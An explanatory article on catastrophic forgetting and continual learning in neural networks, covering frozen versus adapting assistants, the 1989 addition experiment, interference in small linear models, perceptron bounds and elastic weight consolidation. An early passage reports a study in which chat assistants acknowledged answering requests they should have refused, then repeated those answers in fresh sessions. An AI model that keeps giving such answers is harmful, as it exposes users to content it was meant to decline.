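# Catastrophic forgetting, learning from one example, and the difference between frozen models and models that keep learning

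## What changes and what stays fixed when a neural network is used

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the network on examples. Catastrophic forgetting is a large, fast loss of earlier abilities that occurs when training on new material changes the weights. Researchers first saw it in very small networks in the late 1980s, and it still affects the large language models behind today's chat assistants. Partly for that reason, developers release most language models with fixed weights, so using or correcting such a model does not change the network.

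Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to set up a project, and the assistant installs the software packages with a tool called npm. The programmer points out that the team uses a different tool, pnpm, so the assistant redoes the work with pnpm and uses it for the rest of the session. The next morning, the programmer opens a new session and asks for one more package, and the assistant installs it with npm.

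Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, measured how regularly such mistakes return, using a more serious kind of error. They gathered requests that ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had answered but should have refused, criticised the answers in the same conversation, and later sent the same requests in fresh sessions. The assistants acknowledged the fault every time within the original conversation. In fresh sessions on the same day, they repeated it for 137 of 142 requests to ChatGPT and 52 of 54 to Claude. A week later, they repeated it for 140 of the 142 and all 54. The study is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. The few requests that the assistants handled better in fresh sessions are weak evidence of learning, because assistants choose their words partly at random and can handle the same request well one day and badly the next.

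Some users seem to expect a chatbot to remember earlier sessions. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, screened 11,429 programming conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a chatbot that had no such memory. In 450 of them, they found a request that presupposed one of eight abilities the chatbot lacked, including memory of earlier sessions. One cannot tell from chat logs whether those users believed the chatbot could remember or were only asking in case it could.

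### Weights, training and inference

A network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. Write $\theta$ for all the weights together. Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the network's output is far from the right answer and small when it is close. For a language model the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, a token being a word or a piece of one. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L(\theta)$, contains one entry for each weight, which tells how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. One gradient step moves all the weights in the opposite direction:

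$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

The arithmetic can be followed in a network with a single weight $w$, whose output is $w$ times its input. If $w = 2$, the input 3 gives 6. Suppose the right answer is 9. With the squared error as the loss, the loss is 9 and the gradient is $2 \times (6-9) \times 3 = -18$. A learning rate of 0.01 moves $w$ to 2.18 and the output to 6.54, which closes less than a fifth of the gap. A learning rate of 1/18 moves $w$ to 3 and closes the gap in one step, but it also changes the output for the input 1 from 2 to 3. If 2 was right, the update has made a correct answer wrong, which is called interference. The 1989 experiment on addition shows how interference arises in a real network.

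Pretraining and fine-tuning both change a model's weights. Pretraining repeats the gradient step over an enormous collection of text and produces a general model. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller, more specific set of data, such as examples of good answers. Developers may also adjust the weights using people's ratings of the model's answers.

Inference is the use of a trained model. The computer passes the input through the weights to obtain a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. This process reads the weights without changing them. It also does not compare the output with a correct answer, so there is no loss from which to calculate a weight update. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), a proposal for judging whether AI systems keep a stable identity over time, treats a model at inference as a fixed function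 from context to next-token probabilities.

The programmer's correction therefore reaches the model as more input. If $x$ is the request, $c$ the correction and $y$ the answer, the model computes $p(y \mid x, c; \theta)$ in the first session and $p(y \mid x; \theta)$ the next morning. The weights $\theta$ are the same both times. All the improvement came from $c$, which the new session does not contain. The correction may stop working even before the session ends. *The Narrative Continuity Test* also describes models that accept a correction and a little later bring back an equally bad suggestion.

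It is mathematically possible to keep training a model while people use it. A developer could compute a loss from every complaint and immediately take a gradient step. *Teaching AI to learn*, a magazine article in Transformer, argues against this on practical grounds, saying that malicious users could easily train a model to be racist, and that enough updates from even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its initial training.

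### Four levels of adaptation

A system with fixed weights can still change its behaviour, and assistants differ a good deal in how they do so. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI systems into levels by the part that adapts. The state $z_{s,t}$ is everything inside a system after turn $t$ of session $s$ that can affect the next output, including earlier messages, stored notes and the weights. The output for an input $x$ is drawn from the distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. In a frozen system the state never changes, so the same question has the same distribution of answers for every user on every day. At every other level, some part of the state changes.

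| Level | What persists | For how long | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing from earlier queries | Not applicable | The same system for all users |
| In-context | The text of the current session | Until the session ends | The user in that session |
| Storage-based | Notes or records outside the weights | Across sessions, until someone edits or deletes them | One user, or everyone who shares the store |
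| Parameter-based | Changed weights | Across sessions, until a later update or a return to an older copy | One user with a separate copy, or all users of a central model |

Pacchiardi and colleagues call a whole system "frozen" if it carries nothing from one query to the next. More commonly, a frozen model is one whose weights do not change while it is in use. Such a model can be part of a system that adapts in context or through storage, and most current assistants work this way. A system can also adapt at more than one level, as when a chatbot uses both the present conversation and its notes on earlier ones.

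The usual remedy for the programmer's problem is to store corrections. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding assistant, Claude Code, each session begins with a fresh context window (the text the model can take into account at one time). Anthropic advises users to write an instruction into a file when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. Claude Code loads the file at the start of later sessions. The file can cover one person's work, a project or a whole organisation. Claude also keeps its own notes on corrections, which stay until the user or Claude edits or deletes them. Because the notes reach the model as text, like any other input, Anthropic does not guarantee that Claude will follow them.

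ChatGPT's memory stores notes for each user. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2024 version saved mainly what users explicitly asked it to save, and its notes became outdated. For example, a remark about a trip to Singapore could still affect restaurant suggestions after the user had gone home. OpenAI introduced a background process in 2025 and extended it in 2026. This process now creates notes from past chats and revises them over time. OpenAI's help page warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it.

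Some evidence suggests that storage helps with more than preferences, though this evidence comes from Memco, a memory vendor with an obvious interest in the result. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested an agent (a language model that uses tools to work through a task) on simulated banking requests. Stored lessons from corrections raised the agent's success rate to 2.6 times that of the same model with access only to the bank's policy documents.

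Adaptation that changes a model's parameters is still mostly a research subject. A user's correction can also affect the weights more slowly, by contributing to the training of a later model that millions use. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the company may use what users write, including memories, to improve its models for everyone unless the user turns this off. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude both new releases and user-initiated fine-tuning from their levels because neither is a continuous, automatic response to experience.

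### Keeping the old while learning the new

The npm mistake is a counterexample, meaning an observed case in which the model's answer is wrong and the user knows the right one. The most direct way to use a counterexample would be online learning, in which the system updates the model as each example arrives. Continual learning is a more ambitious aim because the model must gain knowledge and skills from a stream of experience while keeping those it learned earlier.

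A survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Continual Learning in Transition*, gives the classical statement of the problem. Tasks arrive in order, each with its own data distribution $\mathcal{D}_i$ and loss $\mathcal{L}_i$. After task $k$, the weights should keep the total

$$\sum_{i \le k} \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_i}[\mathcal{L}_i]$$

low, although the data from earlier tasks are no longer fully available. That last condition causes the trouble. Training can follow the gradient for the current task, but the other terms of the sum concern data that are missing, and a step that lowers the visible term may raise the hidden ones. If it raises them sharply, the network has undergone catastrophic forgetting.

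Stability is a network's ability to keep what it has learned, and plasticity is its ability to learn something new. A network with fixed weights has complete stability and no plasticity. At the learning rate of 1/18, the one-weight network learned the new answer fully but lost the earlier one, while at 0.01 it learned little and its earlier answer moved only from 2 to 2.18. A network with many weights has more room to learn new answers while keeping old ones, and developers can design training to balance the two. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026), a survey of AI in machines that act in the physical world, describes an objective with one term for new tasks, another for earlier abilities, and a third that limits unwanted changes to the weights.

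How much a network forgets appears to depend on how it is trained. Transformer calls the loss sudden and complete, and as inevitable in modern language models as in the tiny networks of the 1980s, which seems too strong. In work that Hou and colleagues review, Ibrahim and colleagues trained models of 405 million and 10 billion weights on new text, mixed in a little of the old, and kept the damage close to negligible. Zheng and colleagues found that part of the measured loss is recoverable, because the network still holds the knowledge but no longer applies it properly to the task. However, Luo and colleagues found that forgetting during fine-tuning grew worse with model size between 1 and 7 billion weights.

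### Three demands on a lesson

People who want a model that "learns from its mistakes" usually want three things. The model should learn from few examples, ideally one, it should keep the lesson, and the lesson should not damage its other abilities. Every case, from the addition experiment of 1989 to the language model that edited its own weights in 2026, has to be judged on all three, because success on one is little evidence of success on the others. The programmer's correction needed a single example and harmed nothing, but it was gone by morning. Retraining a model on all the old data plus the new can preserve both the lesson and the model's other abilities, but it is too slow and expensive to do for one complaint.

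A repair that works once may not last. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) followed 185 tasks that agents had previously failed. One agent used Self-Direction, a procedure that repairs a mistake and retains a lesson for later runs, while a base agent just tried again. Of the tasks that the Self-Direction agent solved at the first new encounter, 76.9% stayed solved through a second and 67.3% through a third, compared with 52.4% and 42.9% for the base agent. Together with the overall success rates, these percentages correspond to 52, 40 and 35 tasks for Self-Direction and 42, 22 and 18 for the base agent. The two agents' results were fairly similar after one encounter, but after three, nearly twice as many tasks had stayed solved with Self-Direction. A test with a single retry would also have counted 24 base-agent successes that did not last.

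Damage to other abilities is even easier to overlook, because it shows only if someone tests for it. A different survey with the same main title, *Physical AI* (2026), subtitled *A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges*, criticises the evaluation of a robot-learning method called RWLA for not testing this. The researchers adapted separate copies of the robot's model, all from the same checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. That can show that each adaptation works, but not whether a later one would have undone an earlier one. To test that, the same system has to learn the tasks one after another and be retested on the earlier ones. The self-editing experiment of November 2026 has a similar limit, because each session began from the original weights, as The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) points out, and the gains did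 not build on one another.

Stored notes can also make a model's behavior worse, even though they don't change its weights. Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions and that it follows long instruction files less reliably. If a programmer adds a line about pnpm to an already long file, Claude may follow an older line less reliably.

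## How one lesson damaged another in the 1989 addition experiment

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published the experiment that made catastrophic forgetting widely known, in a book chapter subtitled *The Sequential Learning Problem*. They trained a network to add two digits, starting with the 17 "ones" facts (1 + 1 through 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 through 1 + 9). Once it got all of them right, they trained it on only the 17 "twos" facts (2 + 1 through 2 + 9, and 1 + 2 through 9 + 2), testing it on both sets after each pass.

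The network learned the twos easily and forgot the ones almost at once. According to French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), the share of correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five passes through the twos. Five passes later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth pass the network could not answer any of them. (One sum in 17 is about 6%, so the 1% is presumably an average over several runs.) The first passes through the twos badly disrupted even the answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets.

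An answer counted as correct only if every output unit came within 0.5 of its target. A network can fail this strict test completely and still hold traces of what it learned. Hetherington and Seidenberg looked for these traces by measuring how long a network took to relearn the old material, and it often relearned very quickly. French adds that later work found cases in which more was lost.

### People, rats and networks

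McCloskey and Cohen's second experiment copied a 1959 study of human memory by Barnes and Underwood. People in that study learned pairs made of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" with "regal", and then a second list that paired the same syllables with other adjectives. They gradually forgot the first list as they learned the second. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on two similar lists. People still recalled about half of the first list after an amount of practice on the second that left the network with almost none of it. McCloskey and Cohen varied the number of hidden units (the units between input and output) and the learning rate, trained for longer on the first list, and froze some of the weights, but none of these changes reduced the forgetting enough. The network learned both lists when they trained it on them together, so it had enough capacity for all the pairs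 and lost the first list only when the second came afterwards.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks that studied items one after another and then had to recognise them. He also found that the networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones declined or fluctuated as learning went on, whereas people usually improve with more study.

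The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still draws the contrast with people, calling humans excellent continual learners and saying that deep networks almost completely lack the ability. Comparing people with the 1989 networks is a little unfair, because the networks began with random weights and had learned nothing but the first list, while Barnes and Underwood's subjects were adults who had known the adjectives for years.

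Animals do not always forget gradually either. French describes experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for food that came after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. Relearning the 40-second interval took them as long as learning the 8-second one, so they seemed to have retained nothing from the first round of training. Rats that had learned both intervals during the same period could later switch between them quickly. French thinks a standard network would behave in nearly the same way, and he considers total loss a reasonable interpretation of the rats' behaviour, though not an established fact.

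### A model with two weights

The cause is visible in a model with two weights and no hidden units. Its output for an input $x = (x_1, x_2)$ is

$$f(x) = w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Suppose training has produced $w = (1, 0)$. The model correctly outputs the target of 1 for an old example, $a = (1, 0)$. It is then given a counterexample, $b = (0.6, 0.8)$, whose target is 0, but it outputs 0.6.

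Many different weight changes would correct $b$. The smallest of them moves $w$ along the direction of $b$, because movement at right angles to $b$ makes the change longer without affecting the output on $b$. For an input $x$ with target $y$, this smallest change is

$$\Delta w = \frac{y - w \cdot x}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\, x$$

Since $b$ has length 1, the change is $-0.6\,b = (-0.36, -0.48)$, and the new weights are $(0.64, -0.48)$. The output on $b$ is now $0.384 - 0.384 = 0$, as it should be, but the output on $a$ has fallen from 1 to 0.64.

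The output for any other input $z$ changes by $\Delta w \cdot z$, which here equals $-0.6\,(b \cdot z)$, so the change depends on how much $z$ overlaps with $b$. For $a$, the inner product $b \cdot a$ is 0.6, so the output drops by 0.36. The input $c = (0.8, -0.6)$ is orthogonal to $b$ ($b \cdot c = 0.48 - 0.48 = 0$), so its output stays at 0.8.

The sums in the 1989 experiment overlap in a similar way. If the two digits are coded separately, 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 share the part that represents the 5 but need different answers. According to French, catastrophic forgetting is most likely when very similar inputs require quite different outputs.

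A lack of capacity cannot explain the loss on $a$, because the weights $(1, -0.75)$ give exactly 1 on $a$ and exactly 0 on $b$. The model can even find them with the same update rule, if it keeps going back and forth between the two examples:

| Step | Weights | Output on $a$ (target 1) | Output on $b$ (target 0) | Output on $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Correct $b$ | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.8 |
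| Correct $a$ | (1, −0.48) | 1 | 0.216 | 1.088 |
| Correct $b$ | (0.870, −0.653) | 0.870 | 0 | 1.088 |
| Correct $a$ | (1, −0.653) | 1 | 0.078 | 1.192 |
| Limit | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |

Each round multiplies the remaining error by 0.36, the square of the inner product of $a$ and $b$. If the two inputs were more alike, with an inner product of 0.99, the factor would be 0.98, and about 13% of the error would remain after a hundred rounds. Returning to old examples like this is a simple form of replay, a standard remedy for forgetting.

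The last column of the table shows a side effect of the remedy. Correcting $b$ never affects $c$, but $c$ has an inner product of 0.8 with $a$, so every correction of $a$ raises the output on $c$, from 0.8 towards 1.25. If 0.8 was the right answer, the model now gets $c$ wrong while fitting $a$ and $b$, the only examples being checked, perfectly. Training on $c$ as well would not help here, because $a$ and $b$ already determine both weights, and a third target would contradict them. A large network can fit many more examples, but its developers cannot list everything it does well, and training can damage whatever they leave out in the same way.

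### Correcting mistakes one at a time

The update that fixed $b$ belongs to a family of online methods that change the weights only when the model gets something wrong. The oldest is the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. It sorts inputs into two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, by taking the sign of $w \cdot x$. After a correct answer it does nothing. After a mistake it adds the input, multiplied by its label, to the weights:

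$$w \leftarrow w + y\,x$$

A classical theorem limits how many mistakes the perceptron can make in total. It assumes that the weights start at zero, that no input is longer than some length $R$, and that some fixed vector $u$ of length 1 classifies every example correctly with a margin of at least $\gamma$, so that $y\,(u \cdot x) \ge \gamma > 0$. The number of mistakes $M$ is then at most

$$M \le \frac{R^2}{\gamma^2}$$

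Each mistake raises $u \cdot w$ by at least $\gamma$, so after $M$ mistakes it is at least $M\gamma$. Each mistake also raises the squared length of $w$ by at most $R^2$, because updates happen only when $w \cdot (y\,x) \le 0$, so the length of $w$ is at most $R\sqrt{M}$. Since $u \cdot w$ cannot exceed the length of $w$, $M\gamma \le R\sqrt{M}$, which gives the bound $M \le R^2/\gamma^2$.

Using the earlier inputs, let $a$ now be labelled $+1$ and $b$ be labelled $-1$. Starting from zero weights, and counting a score of zero as a mistake, the perceptron makes one mistake on $a$ and one on $b$. Its weights are then $w = (0.4, -0.8)$, which classify both examples correctly, with scores of 0.4 for $a$ and $-0.4$ for $b$. The best possible margin for these two examples is $1/\sqrt{5}$, so the theorem allows up to five mistakes. The correction for $b$ did interfere with $a$, lowering its score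 from 1 to 0.4, but $a$ is still classified correctly because only the sign of the score matters.

The bound holds for any number of examples in any order. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes in a million examples. This doesn't rule out catastrophic forgetting, because the theorem counts only mistakes on examples as they arrive. If an update makes the perceptron misclassify an old example and that example comes back, the mistake counts toward the 100. If the example never comes back, as the ones addition facts never did in 1989, it can stay misclassified forever without adding to the count. The assumption of a fixed $u$ also excludes lessons that contradict each other, such as those from a team that used npm last year and uses pnpm now. Finally, the proof requires fixed inputs, but a deep network's hidden layers change during training, so the last layer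 receives a different version of the same input each time.

A perceptron update may also fail to fix the mistake that triggered it, because it adds the same multiple of the input whether the score was slightly or badly wrong. The passive-aggressive update instead makes the smallest change to the weights that brings the output on the current example within a chosen tolerance, and it leaves the weights alone if no change is needed. With a tolerance of zero, this is the update that fixed $b$. Some versions cap the step size, which is sensible when the correction may be wrong. With a cap of 0.3, the first correction would have left the output at 0.3 on $b$ and 0.82 on $a$, halving both the correction to $b$ and the damage to $a$.

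"Smallest" here refers to the distance the weights move, which is a poor predictor of how other answers change. The smallest change that corrects $b$ and also keeps $a$ at 1 is $(0, -0.75)$. Its length is 0.75, compared with 0.6 for the passive-aggressive step. Finding it requires information about $a$, which a method that uses only the current example doesn't have.

### From two weights to a deep network

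In a linear model, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is just the input. That is why the inner product of two inputs measured the interference between them. For a deep network with weights $\theta$, the corresponding quantity is the inner product of the gradients of the output at the two inputs. A gradient step on $b$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the output on $a$ by approximately

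$$\Delta f(a) \approx -\eta\,\ell'_b\;\nabla_\theta f(a) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(b)$$

where $\ell'_b$ is the rate at which the loss on $b$ rises with the output on $b$. If the inner product is zero, the step leaves $a$ alone. If it is large, $a$ moves a good deal, for better or worse depending on its target.

Researchers sometimes apply the same idea to losses instead of outputs, and estimate the change in the loss on $a$ as $-\eta\,\nabla L_a \cdot \nabla L_b$. This estimate misses damage to well-learned examples, because their loss is already at its minimum and any increase appears only in the second-order terms that the formula leaves out. Before the correction, the two-weight model answered $a$ perfectly, so its squared error on $a$ and the gradient of that error were both zero. The formula therefore predicts no change, but the squared error rose to $0.36^2 = 0.13$.

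Even the version for outputs is exact only for a linear model. In a deep network the gradients change as the weights change, so two inputs that hardly interfere at the start of training may interfere later. French suspected early on that the space of possible weights contained cliffs, places where a small change in the weights destroys much of what a network has learned. He cited work by Kolen and Pollack on a network with five units, in which tiny differences in the starting weights greatly changed how long training took. That evidence is indirect, because it concerns training time rather than forgetting.

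Su and Zhang (2026) test this much more directly in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* They taught language models 320 invented facts, chose 64 to protect, and then fine-tuned the models on 128 new ones. For each protected fact, they tracked the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. It is positive as long as the model answers correctly. At the start of the second round of training, they changed the weights slightly in eight directions, measured how each margin changed, and used the results to predict linearly how other small weight changes would affect the margins.

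The forecast described small changes very well, with a correlation of between 0.974 and 0.998 with the measured effects in six models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Su and Zhang then used it to make five predictions about forgetting, registering a criterion for success for each in advance, and all five failed. One failed narrowly, with an average error of 0.060 in the probability of forgetting when the limit was 0.05. Others missed by much more. For example, a statistic meant to identify the facts for which the forecast would be least accurate had a rank correlation of 0.639 with the actual errors in the first data, but only 0.075 on a new set of facts.

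The size of the weight changes explains much of this. In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, Su and Zhang had checked the linear forecast only for changes of up to 0.080, where its relative error was already 0.37. Making the model forget a typical fact takes a change of about 1.4, some 18 times as large. Random variation in an ordinary run of 40 steps adds up to about 0.77, so every run goes beyond the range in which the forecast had been tested, whether or not the model forgets anything. Although the inner product of gradients is a good measure of the interference from a single small step, it is therefore a poor basis for predicting which facts a whole course of fine-tuning will erase.

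Su and Zhang did find a use for the early measurements. They estimated how far a fact's margin might shift because its response to nudges changed during the run, and compared this with the distance from the margin to the point of forgetting. For 1,436 facts the possible shift was smaller than that distance, and the models forgot none of them in any test run. Where the possible shift was at least 16 times the distance, the models forgot 63% of the facts in at least one run. Su and Zhang noticed this pattern only after looking at part of the data. Two later preregistered studies had results consistent with it, but they contained few failures. The method is cautious, since most of the facts it did not mark as safe survived every run. It also depends on plain gradient descent. Under Adam, the optimiser developers more commonly use for language models, the responses stopped being proportional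 to the size of the nudges after about ten steps.

### What separate representations would cost

If overlap causes interference, one remedy is to remove the overlap, which French proposed doing in the hidden layer in the early 1990s. A standard network uses distributed representations, in which each input activates many hidden units and each unit responds to many inputs. For the weights between the hidden layer and the output, the gradient is the activity of the hidden units. Two inputs that activate different hidden units therefore have no overlap in these weights, so changing the weights to correct the answer to one input doesn't change the answer to the other.

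French's method, activation sharpening, slightly raises the activity of the hidden units that respond most strongly to an input and lowers that of the rest. It reduced forgetting considerably, as long as the network did not have to learn too many patterns. In ALCOVE, another network that French reviews, each hidden unit responds only to inputs within an adjustable distance. Increasing this distance makes the units share more inputs, and this overlap increases interference. When the distance is small, the network behaves almost like a lookup table, which stores each answer separately, so changing one does not damage the others.

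A lookup table also cannot answer a question that nobody has entered. The two-weight model shows why the two properties go together. Suppose another input, $d = (0.8, 0.6)$, is similar to $b$ and also has the target 0. Correcting $b$ reduces the output on $d$ from 0.8 to 0.224, which removes 72% of the error on an input that the model was never trained on. The reduction is this large because $b$ and $d$ have an inner product of 0.96, and the same formula gives the 0.36 that $a$ lost. If the model represented every input separately, correcting $b$ would have changed neither the correct output on $a$ nor the wrong output on $d$. The programmer who corrects npm to pnpm wants the correction to apply to tomorrow's request for a different package, which is possible only if the model's representations of the two requests overlap.

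French reports that sparse coding, in which only a few hidden units are active at a time, reduced interference but made networks worse at generalising to new examples and telling inputs apart. A workshop summary with the same main title as the 1989 chapter, *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, describes an attempt at a compromise called prototype biasing. A second network learns a typical representation, or prototype, for each kind of answer. The first network then moves its representation of each new item towards the item's prototype and away from its representation of the previous item, pushing them apart more strongly the more their answers differ. The representations remained distributed and well separated, and forgetting fell significantly.

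Overlap does no harm when two lessons agree, and all sums follow the same rule. Ruiz-Garcia (2021), in *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, repeated the ones-then-twos experiment with a network designed for addition. The network adds two binary numbers digit by digit, carrying as in addition on paper, and its 16 adjustable weights determine what to write down and what to carry. Training on the ones also reduced its error on the twos. When Ruiz-Garcia switched to the twos, the error on the ones kept falling.

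The same network could learn from one sum at a time. Ruiz-Garcia gave it 50 training steps on a random sum, then 50 on another, and so on. The first few sums made it worse on sums it had not seen, because it found weights that happened to work for the current pair of numbers but not for others. In a typical run, the network had learned the rule after about ten of the 930 possible sums, and from then on every new sum improved its answers to the earlier ones. A few of the 70 runs took about ten times as long.

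The result is mostly due to the design, since Ruiz-Garcia built the carrying procedure into the network and left it only 16 numbers to learn. Nobody knows a comparably neat procedure for answering questions in English. The experiment also shows that a good structure cannot make up for missing examples. None of the ones or twos facts requires adding two 1s and a carried 1 in the same position, as 3 + 3 does in binary, so the two weights for that case hardly changed during the ones-then-twos training.

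Pretraining is a more general way to make lessons compatible. McRae and Hetherington first trained networks on a random sample from a domain with a lot of regular structure, and French reports that catastrophic interference then disappeared from later learning. Once a network has learned these regularities, new examples from the domain mostly fit what it already does, so it needs only small corrections. Today's language models have had far more pretraining than any network of the 1990s, but new lessons still don't always fit what they have learned. Su and Zhang also fine-tuned two pretrained models on false statements, such as one might use to rewrite a fact, and then tested them on facts about other subjects that they had previously answered correctly. In twelve sets of runs, they counted 494 cases in which a model lost one of these facts.

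## Protecting old knowledge with elastic weight consolidation

Correcting one answer in the two-weight model without spoiling another required information about the example to be preserved. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores this kind of information compactly. After a network learns a task, EWC computes one number for each weight that estimates how much the task depends on it. During later training, a penalty discourages changes to the important weights. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues developed the method at DeepMind and described it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). They took the idea from neuroscience. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its neurons grow stronger and stay that way for months. If researchers selectively erase those connections, the mouse loses the skill.

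### Springs of different stiffness

Suppose a network has learned task A, ending with the weights $\theta^*_A$, and now has to learn task B. Let $d_i$ be the distance that weight number $i$ has moved from its old value. EWC minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(F_1 d_1^2 + F_2 d_2^2 + \dots\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on task B. Each term in the brackets acts like a spring that pulls one weight back towards its old value. The spring's stiffness depends on $F_i$, the importance of that weight for task A, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts overall. For example, suppose a weight's old value is 0 and the loss on task B is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. The total loss is then lowest at $1/(1 + \lambda F)$. If $\lambda F$ is 0.01, the weight moves almost the whole way, to 0.99. If it is 100, the weight moves only to about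 0.01.

The importance $F_i$ is an entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

To estimate how much each weight matters to task A, a developer runs examples of the task through the trained network, computes the gradient of the log-probability of each answer, squares every entry and averages over the examples. Squaring is necessary because, after training, the gradients from different examples would cancel out in a plain average. Near a minimum, the average of the squares approximates the second derivative of the loss, so it shows how steeply the loss on task A would rise if the weight moved away from its old value.

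The penalty has a justification in Bayesian statistics, which treats training as a search for the weights that are most probable given the data. For two independent sets of data, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_A, \mathcal{D}_B) = \log p(\mathcal{D}_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_A) - \log p(\mathcal{D}_B)$$

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on task B, and the last does not depend on the weights. Everything task A contributes is therefore in the middle term, the posterior distribution after task A. With the exact posterior, a developer could discard task A's data and still find the weights that best suit both tasks. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large network, so EWC uses a Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a bell curve centred on $\theta^*_A$. The logarithm of a bell curve falls with the squared distance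 from its centre, which gives the quadratic penalty. The Fisher values set how narrow the curve is for each weight.

### Shuffled digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They made each new task by choosing a random pixel order and applying it to every image, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. A network with two hidden layers of 400 units learned three of these tasks in turn, with 20 passes through the data for each. With ordinary training, it forgot the earlier tasks. With an equal penalty on changing any weight, it kept the first task much better but could not learn the second properly. With EWC, it learned the new tasks and still remembered the old ones. In longer sequences, EWC's error grew only modestly, whereas earlier methods had given reasonable results on at most two shufflings. A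 replication with the same title, by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting, though it made learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

In a harder experiment, Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew ten Atari games at random from 19 that a standard game-playing network could learn to play at human level. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, for a maximum total of 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 because the agent never learned to play more than one game. With EWC, it learned several, although its total was lower than that of ten separate networks.

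That agent had several advantages. Its network had about four times as many weights as the standard one, and a few of them were specific to each game. It kept a store of recent experience for every game, and the games came back several times, unlike the ones addition facts in the 1989 experiment. EWC began to protect a game only after the agent had played it for 20 million frames.

### What the Fisher values miss

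To find out why EWC performed worse than separate networks, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on one game and added random noise to its weights. Noise that was larger for weights with low Fisher values did less harm than uniform noise, so the values do carry information about which weights matter. But noise limited to changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher values, did as much harm as the noise concentrated on low-Fisher weights, so some weights that looked irrelevant did matter. The Fisher estimate applies only near the old weights, and training on a new task may move the weights well outside that region, as it did in Su and Zhang's tests of linear forecasts.

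EWC can protect a task less because the network has learned it well. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) shows that the Fisher value of a weight in the last layer contains the factor $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to an answer and $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, the factor is 0.16. At 0.99 it is 0.0001, or 1,600 times smaller. Liu and Chang reverse the sign of the network's scores when computing the Fisher values, so that confident correct answers produce large values, and they report clearly better retention than with the original method.

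The penalty also treats the weights as independent. Suppose a linear model has two weights, each with a Fisher value of 1, and one old input, $(1, 1)$, on which its output is $w_1 + w_2$. Raising one weight by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 leaves the old output unchanged, while raising both by 0.5 changes it by 1. The EWC penalty is $0.25\lambda$ in both cases. With the full Fisher matrix, which has an entry for every pair of weights, the penalty would be zero in the first case and $0.5\lambda$ in the second. But for a model with a billion weights, the matrix would have $10^{18}$ entries. For diffusion models, the kind behind many image generators, *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) approximates the matrix by a single direction. This approximation would be exact in the two-weight example.

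EWC also requires knowing when a task ends, because it computes the Fisher values at that point. The researchers knew this in the digit experiments. In the Atari experiment, a separate module inferred from the screen which game was being played, and telling the agent the correct game improved its score only modestly. But Atari games look very different from one another, and the corrections a chatbot receives in a day have no such clear divisions.

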